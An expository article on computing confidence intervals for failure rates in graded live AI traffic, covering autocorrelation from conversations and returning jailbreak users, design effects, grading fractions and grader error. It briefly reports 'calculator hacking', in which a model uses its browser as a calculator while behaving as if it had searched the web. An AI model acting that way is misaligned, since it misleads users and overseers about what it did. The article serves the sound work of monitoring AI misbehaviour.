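# Batch-means confidence intervals for failure rates in live AI traffic

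## Why correlated traffic makes the usual error bar too narrow

Batch means is a statistical method for putting a confidence interval around an average when observations arrive in sequence and tend to resemble their neighbours. Researchers who run computer simulations have used it for decades, and operators of AI models now collect similar data. A company that runs a chatbot or a coding agent will usually have a grader, often another language model, read outputs and mark each one as acceptable or failed. The company decides what counts as a failure, which may be harmful content, a false account of what the model did, or an unfinished task. It then tracks the share of failures and has to judge whether a rise since the previous day reflects a change in the underlying failure rate or only chance.

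The textbook error bar for a proportion assumes that the outputs are independent, but in user traffic they often aren't. One person who finds a way around a model's refusals may produce a dozen failures in an afternoon, and those failures carry much less information about the general failure rate than a dozen from unrelated users. The textbook formula does not account for this correlation, so it gives an error bar that is too narrow, sometimes several times too narrow.

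### The usual error bar

Number the graded outputs in order of arrival. The failure indicator Xₜ equals 1 if the grader marks output t as a failure and 0 otherwise. After n outputs, the running failure rate is the mean of the indicators:

p̂ = (X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ) / n

The operator may take this mean over all outputs so far or over a window such as the last day. Either way, it estimates p, the underlying probability that an output fails.

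A single indicator has variance p(1 − p). If the outputs are independent, so that knowing one grade does not help to predict another, the variances add, and the mean of n indicators has variance p(1 − p)/n. The square root of that, √(p(1 − p)/n), is the standard error, which is the typical distance between p̂ and p. By the central limit theorem, p̂ is approximately normal for large n, so the range p̂ ± 1.96 standard errors, called the independent-samples interval, should contain p about 95% of the time.

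The 95% refers to coverage, the share of intervals that would contain p if the same service produced many fresh streams under the same conditions and we computed a new interval from each. If an interval advertised at 95% covers p only 60% of the time, someone using it will mistake ordinary noise for a real departure eight times as often as intended.

OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured misbehaviour in de-identified ChatGPT traffic. For GPT-5.4, it reports 3.7 failures per 100,000 assistant turns for self-harm content and 110.2 for sexual content. Its error bars show one Bernoulli standard error, which is the formula above. With a sample of about 700,000 turns, that is roughly 4 per 100,000 for the larger rate. The study sampled turns uniformly at random, so the formula is more likely to be valid there than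 on a dashboard that grades consecutive outputs.

### The variance of a mean of related outputs

For two outputs, the variance of the sum is Var(X₁) + Var(X₂) + 2 Cov(X₁, X₂). The independent-samples formula omits the covariance term, which is positive when the two outputs fail together more often than they would by chance. With n outputs there is one such term for every pair, and the number of pairs grows much faster than n, so even small covariances can add up to a large total.

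To keep the bookkeeping manageable, suppose that the stream is stationary, meaning that its statistical properties do not change over time. The covariance of two indicators then depends only on how far apart they stand. Write γₖ for the covariance of two indicators k places apart, the autocovariance at lag k, with γ₀ = p(1 − p) for the ordinary variance. A stream of n outputs contains n − k pairs at distance k. Adding up all the pairs and dividing by n² gives

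Var(p̂) = (1/n) × [γ₀ + 2(1 − 1/n)γ₁ + 2(1 − 2/n)γ₂ + … + 2(1/n)γₙ₋₁]

As n grows, the weight on each fixed lag approaches 1. If the covariances die away fast enough for their sum to settle, n × Var(p̂) approaches the long-run variance:

σ² = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + γ₃ + …)

σ² has several names in the literature. Wu (2009) calls it the "time-average variance constant" in *Recursive Estimation of Time-Average Variance Constants*, and Agrawal, Prashanth and Maguluri (2024) call it the "asymptotic variance" in *Markov Chain Variance Estimation*. Both papers state a central limit theorem in which, under suitable conditions, p̂ is still approximately normal but has variance σ²/n instead of γ₀/n. The interval therefore keeps its form, p̂ ± 1.96 σ/√n, and only the width changes. Wu points out that when the dependence fades too slowly, σ² may not exist, and no multiple of 1/√n then gives the right width.

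Dependence between outputs multiplies the variance of the mean by τ = σ²/γ₀, the variance inflation factor. Equivalently, τ = 1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + …), where ρₖ = γₖ/γ₀ is the autocorrelation at lag k. Dividing n by τ gives the effective sample size, the number of independent outputs that would yield an equally precise estimate of the failure rate.

This kind of dependence leaves p̂ unbiased, but the usual error bar needs to be √τ times as wide. Collecting more outputs does not correct the problem, because the correct and incorrect bars narrow in the same proportion and the coverage stays the same. Under the normal approximation, the usual 95% interval has the following coverage.

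| Inflation factor τ | Effective sample size of a million outputs | Correct width ÷ usual width | Actual coverage of the usual interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1.0 | 95% |
| 2 | 500,000 | 1.4 | 83% |
| 4 | 250,000 | 2.0 | 67% |
| 10 | 100,000 | 3.2 | 46% |
| 19 | 52,632 | 4.4 | 35% |
| 50 | 20,000 | 7.1 | 22% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10.0 | 16% |

In principle τ can also fall below 1. An operator who suspends an account after its first flagged output makes a second failure from that account less likely, which lowers the covariances. Most mechanisms in user traffic raise them instead.

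### A running example

Suppose a million graded outputs have a failure rate of 0.001, about the rate of sexual content in OpenAI's data, and the failures come in runs of about ten. The simplest model of this is a two-state Markov chain, in which the probability that an output fails depends only on whether the previous one failed. An output fails with probability a = 0.0001 if the previous one was acceptable, and is acceptable with probability b = 0.0999 if the previous one failed.

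The long-run share of failures in such a chain is a/(a + b), which is 0.001. A run of failures lasts 1/b outputs on average, or about ten, and the failure-free stretches between runs average 1/a outputs, or 10,000. A million outputs therefore contain about 1,000 failures in about 100 runs.

The autocorrelation takes a few lines. Let qₖ be the probability that an output fails, given that the output k places earlier failed. Moving one step further along, the chain either stays in failure or enters it afresh, so

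qₖ₊₁ = (1 − b)qₖ + a(1 − qₖ) = a + 0.9qₖ

Since p = a + 0.9p, subtracting p from both sides of the equation for qₖ₊₁ gives qₖ₊₁ − p = 0.9(qₖ − p), so the excess risk qₖ − p shrinks by a tenth at each step. Starting from q₀ = 1, this gives qₖ = p + (1 − p) × 0.9ᵏ. The autocovariance at lag k is p × qₖ − p², or p(1 − p) × 0.9ᵏ. Dividing by the variance, p(1 − p), gives an autocorrelation of 0.9ᵏ.

The sum 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … equals 9, so τ = 1 + 2 × 9 = 19, which is also (1 + 0.9)/(1 − 0.9). Under independence the standard error would be 0.0000316. The true one is √19 times as large, about 0.000138. Around an estimate of 0.001, the usual interval runs from 0.00094 to 0.00106 and the correct one from 0.00073 to 0.00127. The usual interval extends only 0.45 true standard errors to either side of the estimate, so if the estimate is normally distributed, the interval contains the true rate about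 35% of the time. Someone who compares two such days at the 5% level with the usual formula will find a "significant" change about 65% of the time when nothing has changed.

Counting the runs gives the same number and perhaps shows more clearly where it comes from. When bursts of related failures start rarely and independently of each other, the variance of the total number of failures is the expected number of bursts times the mean squared burst size. The bursts in this chain are runs with a mean length of 10 and a mean squared length of 190, so the variance is 100 × 190 = 19,000, compared with 1,000 for unrelated failures. For rare failures in general, τ is close to the mean squared burst size divided by the mean burst size. If every run had been exactly ten long, τ would have been 10. The other nine comes from the variation in length, because a few long runs contribute a disproportionate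 share of the variance.

The infinite sum in σ² is a limit, and it overstates the variance for short windows. The leading correction is G/n, where G = −2(γ₁ + 2γ₂ + 3γ₃ + …) is called the bias constant. Here G is −180γ₀. The correction is negligible over a million outputs, but the inflation factor falls from 19 to 17.2 over a window of 100 outputs and to 7.3 over a window of ten, because a short window contains no pairs of outputs at the longer lags.

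Simulations support this arithmetic. *Trend-concordance grey incidence with likelinesses closed-form small-sample inference without elicited prior densities* (2026) includes a test on a two-state chain with a lag-one autocorrelation of only 0.2, which corresponds to τ = 1.5. Theory predicts that a nominal 90% interval covers 82% of the time in this case. In the simulation, coverage fell 7 to 8 points below the nominal level, and was 80% with 40 observations.

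In 2,000 simulated streams of 4,000 observations each, *Margin Certificates for Voting Classifiers under Mixing Dependence* (2026) reports that coverage of the independent-samples interval fell from 94.4% without dependence to 43.6% at the strongest setting. The paper's own correction made the interval ten times as wide at that setting, and the wider interval covered the truth in every stream. Coverage of 43.6% implies that dependence inflated the variance by a factor of about 11 or 12, so an interval about 3.4 times as wide would have been enough to restore the intended coverage. A cautious guess at τ therefore protects coverage but loses much of the precision, which is why it is better to estimate σ² from the stream itself.

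### Where the dependence comes from

The most immediate source of correlation is the conversation. A harmful premise that a model accepted at turn three is usually still in its context at turn four. In ordinary chat, though, conversations alone may not add much correlation. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations, averages 2.5 turns per conversation, and 59% of its conversations have only one turn. If every conversation had the average length and failed or succeeded as a block, τ would be about 2.5. The real figure could be higher, because 3.7% of conversations run past ten turns. Conversations could add much more correlation in agentic traffic. Williams and colleagues note that a typical agentic task can involve hundreds of tool calls, so an operator who grades each step could have hundreds of graded steps in one conversation.

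Returning users can produce larger bursts. In the same *WildChat* data, 211 users (counted by internet address) submitted one jailbreak prompt, a text designed to get around a model's refusals, 3,903 times. Automated classifiers flagged 62% of the responses, or about 2,400, which is about 11 per user. If those users acted independently, the burst formula gives an inflation factor of 11 or more for this group of failures. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and today's models refuse differently, so the flag rate doesn't apply to them, but the concentration of attempts among a few users seems less likely to have changed.

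Users also often act at the same time, whether or not they coordinate. Zhao and colleagues found that many of the jailbreak prompts were exact copies of texts circulating online, including one sent by 531 users, so a single popular post can lead to failures across hundreds of accounts. In *A Year in LLM Serving*, Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) analysed 6.12 billion requests to a commercial platform and found that many users of one popular model became active within the same few days. They suggest that one explanation is related accounts or coordinated applications, such as accounts that split traffic to stay under the platform's limits. A news event can have a similar effect without coordination, when thousands of people ask about the same shooting or election and the model has the same weakness each time.

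Time of day has a less direct effect. Nixon and colleagues found pronounced daily cycles, as did Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025) in *ServeGen*, a study of Alibaba's model-serving traffic. If users ask for code during office hours and role-play in the evening, and the two fail at different rates, then outputs from the same hour share a failure rate and are correlated for that reason alone. Such slow changes also make the assumption of stationarity less plausible.

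Finally, outputs depend on shared components. An operator who edits a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, changes the odds of failure for all users. An outdated document in a retrieval system can cause errors in every answer that draws on it, and a grader with a systematic error will misjudge similar outputs in the same way.

### What the published record contains

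It is hard to say how strong these effects are in practice. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a measurement of the autocorrelation of failures in a live AI service's logs, or of the correlation between failures for the same user. Several studies measure related but different quantities.

Nixon and colleagues report positive autocorrelation in the times between requests, so busy periods tend to follow busy periods, but traffic can surge without any change in how often the model fails. *ShareChat* (2025), a dataset of public chatbot conversations, correlates the average toxicity of users' turns in each conversation with that of the model's turns. This is relevant to whether hostile users get hostile answers, but it doesn't show whether one failed conversation makes the next more likely to fail. Williams and colleagues provide the most suggestive evidence, though it is indirect.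 They found that, for the median category, misbehaviour rates varied more within the life of one model than between one model and its successor, although they caution that system-prompt updates confound the comparison. Outputs from the same week of high or low misbehaviour are correlated with each other, whatever the cause.

An outside researcher could attempt the measurement on public logs. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses scrambled IP addresses to link conversations in a later release of *WildChat*. It describes this method as far less reliable than the logins and cookies available for Microsoft's Bing Copilot, and treats the user-level results with caution.

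Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) made the one attempt to model sequential failure directly, in *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 benchmark questions one after another in a single long conversation. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, in which the conversation moves between better and worse states that can't be observed directly. For Claude's reasoning tasks, they chose a model with three persistent states, with success rates of 95%, 66% and 16%. The resulting intervals were much wider than those from a model that treats outcomes as independent.

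The wider interval is weaker evidence of dependence than it looks, because most of the extra width seems to come from the flexibility of the model. When the team shuffled the outcomes at random, which destroys any sequential pattern, the interval became slightly wider. On simulated data with dependence built in, the width was 0.162, against 0.024 for the independent model. On simulated data without dependence, it was still 0.146, against 0.026. The team leaves real interaction logs to future work.

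Xingyu Zhao, a member of that team, makes the general argument in a later essay, *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026). He starts from traditional software reliability, where engineers test a system under representative use and report a failure probability with a confidence bound. The familiar binomial bound requires independent trials. Zhao argues that an assessor has to justify that assumption for each system, and that running more tests does not establish it. He finds it hard to justify for language models because requests can share users, incidents, retrieved documents, caches and serving routes. Two thousand responses may therefore contain substantially less information than two thousand independent trials.

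Zhao does not quantify "substantially less", but he imagines a customer-support model that passes only if the upper 95% confidence bound on serious failures is below 2.5% of conversations. The observed rate is 1.8%. If that rate came from 2,000 conversations, the upper bound under independence would be 2.3% and the model would pass. With an inflation factor of 5, the bound would be 2.9%, the value in Zhao's example, and the model would fail. An inflation factor of just over 2 is enough to make the model fail.

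He mainly recommends that operators preserve the order of outputs, the boundaries of conversations, and identifiers for users and service components, as far as privacy allows. He lists several statistical remedies and regards none as right for every case. The essay is a research agenda with no new data, so it supports the claim that dependence is plausible and consequential but provides no estimate of τ for any actual service.

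### Many users in one stream

On a busy service, a near-zero correlation between adjacent outputs is almost no evidence that the usual formula is safe to use.

Suppose 1,000 users each generate an independent copy of the running example, and the service receives one output from each user in strict rotation. Outputs fewer than 1,000 places apart come from different users, so their correlation is zero. At lag 1,000 the rotation returns to the same user, and the correlation is 0.9; at lag 2,000 it is 0.81. Interleaving moves the correlation to longer lags, but the autocorrelations still sum to 9 and τ is still 19.

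Real users do not take turns. If each output comes from one of the 1,000 users at random, the correlation at lag one is 0.9/1,000 = 0.0009, and it decays over roughly 10,000 outputs. The autocorrelations again sum to 9. An estimate of a single autocorrelation from a million independent outputs has a standard error of about 0.001, so a correlation of 0.0009 is too small to detect. The original single-user stream contains about 900 pairs of adjacent failures, the interleaved stream about 1.9 on average, and a stream of unrelated failures about 1.0. Nobody could distinguish the last two counts using one day's data, yet the interleaved stream needs an error bar 4.4 times as wide as the unrelated one.

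Users are often easier to reason about than lags. Suppose each user contributes k outputs, any two outputs from the same user have correlation r, and different users are independent. One user's total then has variance kγ₀ + k(k − 1)rγ₀. Summing over users and dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean, (γ₀/n) × [1 + (k − 1)r]. The factor in brackets is the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, takes from the survey statistician Kish. It takes the place of τ and does not depend on the order in which the outputs arrive.

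When r = 0, the grouping has no effect, and when r = 1, each user counts as a single observation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes standard errors that allow for groups of related benchmark questions as a "sliding scale" between these cases. User-clustered errors apply the same idea to traffic.

Differences between users can create a correlation r even when no failure causes another, and r can matter even when it is small. Suppose one user in a hundred spends their time on jailbreaks and gets a failure 10% of the time, while everybody else gets none. The overall rate is again 0.001, and r is about 0.1. The design effect is 2.9 at 20 outputs per user and 20.7 at 200. With more outputs per user, a smaller r has the same effect. For a thousand users with a thousand outputs each, an r of only 0.018 gives a design effect of 19.

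When some users send more traffic than others, the k in the formula must be the average number of outputs that come from the same user as a randomly chosen output. This is larger than the plain average per user because heavy users are more likely to be chosen. Xiang and colleagues found that 29 of the 2,412 clients of one Alibaba model sent 90% of its requests. In a million outputs with that split, k is at least 27,900, and a within-client correlation r of just 0.001 would give a design effect of about 29. Many of these heavy clients are presumably applications with numerous users, so r may well be tiny. An operator who regards the list of clients as fixed would also treat differences between clients differently, because the interval would then describe the failure rate for those particular clients.

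Data from the same study suggest that related outputs can be thousands of requests apart. Alibaba's DeepSeek-R1 service received 1.96 million requests in twelve hours, about 45 per second, and successive turns of a conversation were typically around 100 seconds apart. About 4,500 requests from other conversations therefore arrive between one turn and the next. A plot of the first hundred autocorrelations, which many statistics packages would draw, ends long before the next turn of a typical conversation.

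## Which rate the interval describes

A failure rate of 0.1% on Monday's dashboard can refer to three quantities, and each needs its own error bar. The realised rate is the share of failures among all outputs the service produced on Monday. Once the day is over it is a fixed number, and an operator needs it for an incident report or a count of affected users. The long-run mean is p, the probability of failure under the process that generated Monday's traffic, including the model, the system prompt and the users' habits. An operator needs it to judge whether a new model fails more often than the old one. The next-window rate is the realised rate over future outputs, such as Tuesday's, and it matters for setting an alert threshold or promising a customer a level of service.

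*Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) traces the idea of a fixed, finite population to Neyman and Bowley in the 1920s, and that of a hypothetical, infinite one to Student, who in 1908 assumed an indefinitely large population that "need not actually exist". The long-run mean p describes a population of Student's kind, because it is an average over all the Mondays that the same process might have produced, only one of which happened.

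If the grader reads every output, the operator knows the realised rate exactly, apart from grading mistakes, so the error bar for that rate has zero width. *Sampling-based vs. Design-based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis* (2017) makes this point about regressions on complete populations, and adds that researchers typically report standard errors anyway, on the grounds that the data came from a larger population. Similarly, an interval on a dashboard that grades everything can only describe the long-run mean or the rate in a future window. For both, the dependence between outputs matters.

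### A random sample from the log

Grading every output is expensive, so suppose that the log holds N outputs and the operator grades n of them, chosen uniformly at random without replacement. Write f = n/N for the fraction graded and P for the realised rate. Each output in the log already has the grade it would receive, even if the grader never reads it, so only the choice of outputs is random. The variance of the sample's failure rate p̂ around P is then

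(1 − f) × N/(N − 1) × P(1 − P)/n

The formula contains no autocovariances because a uniform draw is equally likely to include any pair of outputs, whether they are neighbours or a week apart. Shuffling the log beforehand would therefore not change the distribution of p̂. When f is small, the formula gives nearly the square of the usual standard error, so the independent-samples interval is right for the realised rate even when the traffic is heavily correlated. As f grows, the interval becomes too wide because it ignores the factor 1 − f.

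In the running example, a random sample of 10,000 of the million outputs gives a standard error of about 0.00031 for the realised rate. This standard error would be the same if the thousand failures were scattered evenly through the day instead of falling in a hundred runs.

Survey statisticians call this design-based inference, because its validity comes from how the investigator chose the sample. According to *Propensity Score Propagation* (2026), classical survey estimators are valid for the finite population whenever the investigator knows each unit's probability of inclusion. The investigator doesn't have to assume anything about how the population arose, but has to draw the sample the way the formula describes. Ten thousand consecutive outputs are not a random sample of the day's outputs, and neither are all the outputs of a few hundred randomly chosen conversations.

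### How the fraction graded changes the long-run error

The same p̂ also estimates the long-run mean, but with a second source of error. The sample may differ from Monday's traffic, which may itself differ from the process that generated it.

The variance follows from an argument about pairs. Let c be the average covariance between two different outputs in the log. The realised rate is a mean of N indicators, so its variance is (γ₀ + (N − 1)c)/N. For a long window this equals τγ₀/N, which makes c = (τ − 1)γ₀/(N − 1). Two graded outputs are a random pair from the log, so their covariance is also c on average, and the variance of the sample mean is

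Var(p̂) = (γ₀ + (n − 1)c)/n = (γ₀/n) × [1 + (τ − 1)(n − 1)/(N − 1)]

For large n, (n − 1)/(N − 1) is almost exactly f, so the variance is 1 + f(τ − 1) times what the usual formula gives. With τ = 19, this factor is 1.18 if the operator grades 1% of the outputs and 19 if the operator grades all of them. The table applies this formula to the million outputs of the running example.

| Fraction graded | Variance ratio | Effective sample size | Coverage of the usual 95% interval for p |
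|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.18 | 8,475 | 93% |
| 5% | 1.9 | 26,316 | 84% |
| 10% | 2.8 | 35,714 | 76% |
| 20% | 4.6 | 43,478 | 64% |
| 100% | 19 | 52,632 | 35% |

The coverage figures use the normal approximation, which is rough in the top row because a 1% sample contains only about ten failures. Measured by effective sample size, grading 5% of the traffic gives an operator half the information about p that grading all of it would. However, the usual interval becomes less reliable as the graded fraction rises.

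Multiplying out the ratio splits the variance into (1 − f)γ₀/n, which comes from the draw, and τγ₀/N, which comes from the traffic. The variance in *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (Skalnes and Oberst, 2026) has the same structure in a more general setting. Scaled by n, it is a design part plus n/N times a model part. The paper assumes independent units, which corresponds to τ = 1, and the two parts then add up to the usual γ₀/n. A similar formula holds for point processes, which treat events as points on a time line. *Ridge-penalised spectral least-squares estimation for point processes* (Martinez Herrera and Cheysson, 2026) gives the spectral density of a process after each point is deleted at random with a fixed probability. At frequency zero, this result implies that if the variance of the count is D times its mean before the deletions, it is 1 + q(D − 1) times the new mean afterwards,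 where q is the share of points kept. For rare failures D is nearly τ, so the two formulas agree.

Spreading the grading budget over the whole window gives a clearly more precise estimate than grading a block. In the running example, ten thousand consecutive outputs have an effective sample size of about 526, against 8,475 for ten thousand random ones. Owen (2015) analyses the same trade-off for computer simulations in *Statistically efficient thinning of a Markov chain sampler*. Discarding observations does not improve precision when evaluating them takes no time or money, but it does when each evaluation takes a lot of either and correlations decay slowly. Language-model grading seems to fit the second case well, since the traffic arrives anyway and the operator pays for each grade.

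Whether taking every hundredth output is better than taking a random 1% depends on how far apart the correlated outputs are. In the running example, outputs a hundred places apart have a correlation of about 0.00003, so the ratio falls from 1.18 with random selection to almost exactly 1. But if a thousand users take strict turns, every hundredth output comes from the same ten users, and the ratio goes back up to 19. Random selection gives 1.18 in both cases because only the sum of the autocorrelations enters the formula.

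### Slow variation in heavy traffic

Despite the ratio of 1.18, an operator who grades 1% can ignore dependence only if τ is moderate. On a busy service, τ can reach the thousands.

Suppose a service produces 100 million outputs a day. Its failure probability averages 0.001 but drifts slowly, with a standard deviation of 0.0002, as news, users and system prompts change. If the probabilities at two moments t days apart have a correlation of e⁻ᵗ, then two outputs t days apart have a covariance of 0.0002² × e⁻ᵗ. This is tiny, but each output covaries this way with hundreds of millions of others. The autocovariances sum to about 0.0002² × 100 million = 4, and dividing twice that sum by γ₀, which is about 0.001, gives a τ of about 8,000.

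If the operator grades 0.1% of this traffic, or 100,000 outputs a day, the variance ratio is about 9 and the usual 95% interval covers the long-run mean only 49% of the time. If the operator grades 0.01%, the ratio is still 1.8. To bring it down to 1.18, the operator could grade only about 2,250 outputs a day, of which two or three would be failures.

Growth in traffic doesn't help either. If the number of users doubles while the failure probability drifts at the same pace, each day of correlation contains twice as many outputs, so τ doubles. With a fixed daily grading budget, f halves, so fτ stays the same. The usual formula's accuracy therefore depends on the number of outputs graded per day, and even a small percentage of very heavy traffic can be too many.

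The operator in this example grades three million outputs over a month. The usual standard error is 1.8% of the failure rate, but the correct one is about 5.5%. Grading all three billion outputs would reduce it only to 5.2%, because the remaining error comes from variation in the process itself, which the operator can average out only by collecting data over a longer period.

### The next window

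Someone who uses p̂ to predict the next window has to add the variance of that window's own traffic. If it will contain M outputs, and both windows are long compared with the dependence, the variance of the prediction error is

(γ₀/n) × [1 + f(τ − 1)] + τγ₀/M

When the operator grades everything, this simplifies to σ²(1/n + 1/M). For two days of equal size, the prediction interval is √2 times as wide as the interval for the long-run mean. The extra term, σ²/M, is the same whether the operator grades 1% or 100% of today's outputs, because it depends on what users will do tomorrow.

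Economists face the same problem when they forecast averages over decades. *Long-term prediction intervals of economic time series* (Chudý, Karmakar and Wu, 2019) compares several methods. For series with short memory, a formula from Müller and Watson includes the terms for both windows, while a simpler one from Zhou and colleagues uses only σ²/M and treats the estimated mean as exact. If the future window is half as long as the past one, leaving out the past window's term is enough alone to reduce the coverage of a 95% interval to 89%. In the paper's simulations, the simpler intervals became too narrow as the horizon grew. With long-memory data, in which correlations fade very slowly, they reached only half of their nominal coverage.

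For the running example, the half-widths of correct 95% intervals are as follows. The next window also has a million outputs.

| Quantity | All million outputs graded | Random 10,000 graded |
|---|---|---|
| Realised rate | 0 | 0.00062 |
| Long-run mean | 0.00027 | 0.00067 |
| Next-window rate | 0.00038 | 0.00073 |

The usual formula gives 0.00006 for the fully graded day, which is wrong for all three quantities. For the random sample, it gives 0.00062, which is right for the realised rate and slightly too small for the other two.

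### What OpenAI's error bars describe

OpenAI's deployment-simulation study sampled user turns uniformly, so the usual formula works. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from two weeks of GPT-5.4 traffic, and about 200,000 each came from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. A grader built on GPT-5 Thinking judged only the final assistant turn in each case. The study's error bars show one Bernoulli standard error and should contain the true value about 68% of the time. Doubling them raises this to about 95%.

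These error bars are valid for the realised rate in the traffic that was eligible for sampling, which was only part of ChatGPT's traffic. The study excluded temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, API traffic, employees, enterprise customers, and everyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models.

Sexual content rose from 88.7 per 100,000 turns with GPT-5.2 to 110.2 with GPT-5.4. The sample sizes imply standard errors of about 6.7 and 4.0, so the difference of 21.5 is 2.8 times its standard error, and the realised rate was very likely higher in the GPT-5.4 window. This doesn't show that GPT-5.4 is more prone to the failure. That claim is about long-run means, for which the error bars would have to be wider by a factor of the square root of 1 + f(τ − 1). The study gives neither the total number of eligible turns, which is needed to calculate f, nor an estimate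 of τ. The fraction graded, f, was presumably very small, but τ may be very large because the rates varied considerably within the life of a single model.

The main purpose of the study was to forecast the rates of a model not yet released, and sampling error was a minor part of the forecasting problem. Williams and colleagues predicted that "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web, would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 turns. The realised rate was 35.2, with a standard error of about 2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. In the companion post *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) treat the production rates as ground truth for forecasts based on public chats. Ignoring the sampling error in those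 rates seems reasonable, because the forecast errors were much larger, with 95% of forecasts falling within a factor of about eleven of the production rate.

### Daily prevalence at Pinterest

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) is the most complete published account of design-based monitoring. It describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year to estimate prevalence, the fraction of a day's views that went to content violating a given policy. Prevalence is a realised rate, with views in place of outputs.

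Violations are rare, so a uniform sample would contain few of them. Pinterest instead samples items with probability proportional to their views multiplied by a risk score from an existing safety model. A language model then labels the sampled items. To correct for the oversampling, the estimator divides each item's contribution by its probability of selection, so an item ten times as likely to be sampled counts a tenth as much. The estimated prevalence is the weighted number of violating views divided by the weighted number of all views. A poor risk score makes the interval wider but does not bias the estimate.

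At a fixed labelling budget, using the risk score raised the share of violations in Pinterest's samples by a factor of 6 to 11. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, using the score narrowed the interval by about 46%. When the team relied on the score more heavily, by raising it to the fourth power, a few items with extreme weights dominated the estimates and the interval became 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. An operator of a language model could similarly use a cheap classifier to choose which outputs to send to the expensive grader.

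Pinterest's dashboards show 95% intervals for each day's realised prevalence, computed from the variation between sampled items. The alerts instead compare seven-day averages and notify an engineer when the change exceeds the smallest that the team expects to detect, typically 5% to 6.5% of the mean. The basic formula for that threshold treats daily fluctuations as independent, but Dobi and colleagues point out that correlation between days increases the variance of the weekly average. They therefore regard the formula as a best case and check it against historical data. For example, if the correlation were 0.5 between successive days and halved with each further day, the variance would be 2.4 times as large as with independent days.

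Fresh random samples have independent sampling errors, so this correlation must have another cause. The team found that in many policy areas, changes in the mix of topics and in the quality of the labels contributed more to daily movements than sampling error did. Labelling more items would narrow the daily interval but would not reduce these movements.

### What monitoring tools display

Commercial tools for monitoring language models commonly let the operator grade a sample of live traffic. LangChain recommends filters and sampling rates to control costs in its LangSmith product, and Langfuse's rules also include a sampling rate. For its own documentation chatbot, Langfuse (2026) set up a dashboard of average scores, score counts and costs over time, with alerts when a measure crosses a threshold. The configurable "intervals" in the trend charts of Langfuse's *Score Analytics* are time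 bins, from five minutes to a year. It is unclear whether any of these products shows a confidence interval by default.

Fiddler's *configure evaluator downsampling* gives more specific advice about a feature that is still in private preview and grades everything by default. For trend monitoring, it describes a sample of 5% to 20% as often equivalent to full coverage and recommends at least 1,000 graded traces per monitoring window (each trace is the record of one request or task with all its steps). It doesn't mention confidence intervals. A thousand traces may be enough to follow an average quality score, but at a failure rate of 0.001 they contain one failure on average and none 37% of the time.

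Fiddler also samples whole traces, so the grader reads either every matching step of an agent's task or none. This is sensible for judging the task, but the steps are not a uniform random sample, so the usual formula applied to steps is wrong even for the realised rate. With 20 steps per trace and a correlation of 0.3 between steps of the same trace, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The operator can avoid the problem by counting failed traces or by computing the variance from trace totals.

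At least one tool, the machine-learning monitoring library NannyML, does draw a band on its plots. *Calculating Sampling Error*, in NannyML's documentation, defines the band as plus or minus three standard errors. For binary classifiers, NannyML's source code computes the standard error by dividing a standard deviation from reference data by the square root of the sample size, with no term for autocorrelation. Three standard errors should cover 99.7% of the fluctuations, but on a fully graded stream with τ = 19, a band of this kind would cover about 51%.

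Elastic's search engine, Elasticsearch, also reports a confidence interval with approximate queries, which use only a sample of the data, to help users decide whether a slower, exact query is worth running. Such an interval is for the answer that the complete log would give, so it describes the realised rate.

### When the grader is wrong

All these intervals estimate the rate at which the grader marks outputs as failures. If the grader makes mistakes, this rate generally differs from the true failure rate, and even an accurate standard error doesn't account for the difference.

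Let θ be the true failure rate, s the grader's sensitivity (the share of true failures that it marks) and u its false-positive rate (the share of acceptable outputs that it marks). On average, the grader reports a failure rate of sθ + u(1 − θ). False positives matter most when failures are rare. Suppose the running example has 1,000 true failures, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It marks 900 of the true failures and 999 acceptable outputs, so the dashboard shows a rate of 0.0019 instead of 0.001. Dobi and colleagues use the same error rates to show that a grader that is right on 99.9% of acceptable content can nearly double the measured prevalence.

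Grader errors distort comparisons between days less, provided that the error rates stay constant, but they still make changes look smaller. If the true rate doubled to 0.002, the rate on the dashboard would rise by 47%, from 0.0019 to 0.0028. For comparisons between models, constant error rates are a strong assumption. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against reusing one calibration for several models without justification, and finds that when two models are nearly tied, even a modest remaining bias can make the worse one appear better.

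The standard remedy is to have people label some of the outputs that the grader has judged, estimate s and u from them, and solve the equation for the true rate:

θ = (reported rate − u) / (s − u)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from epidemiology. Here it gives (0.001899 − 0.001)/(0.9 − 0.001), or 0.001. Since s and u are themselves estimates, the interval has to reflect their uncertainty as well as that of the reported rate, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. Estimating u precisely can take many human labels. Among 10,000 outputs that people have labeled acceptable, about ten will be false positives, and the resulting uncertainty in u alone gives the corrected rate a 95% margin of about ±0.0007.

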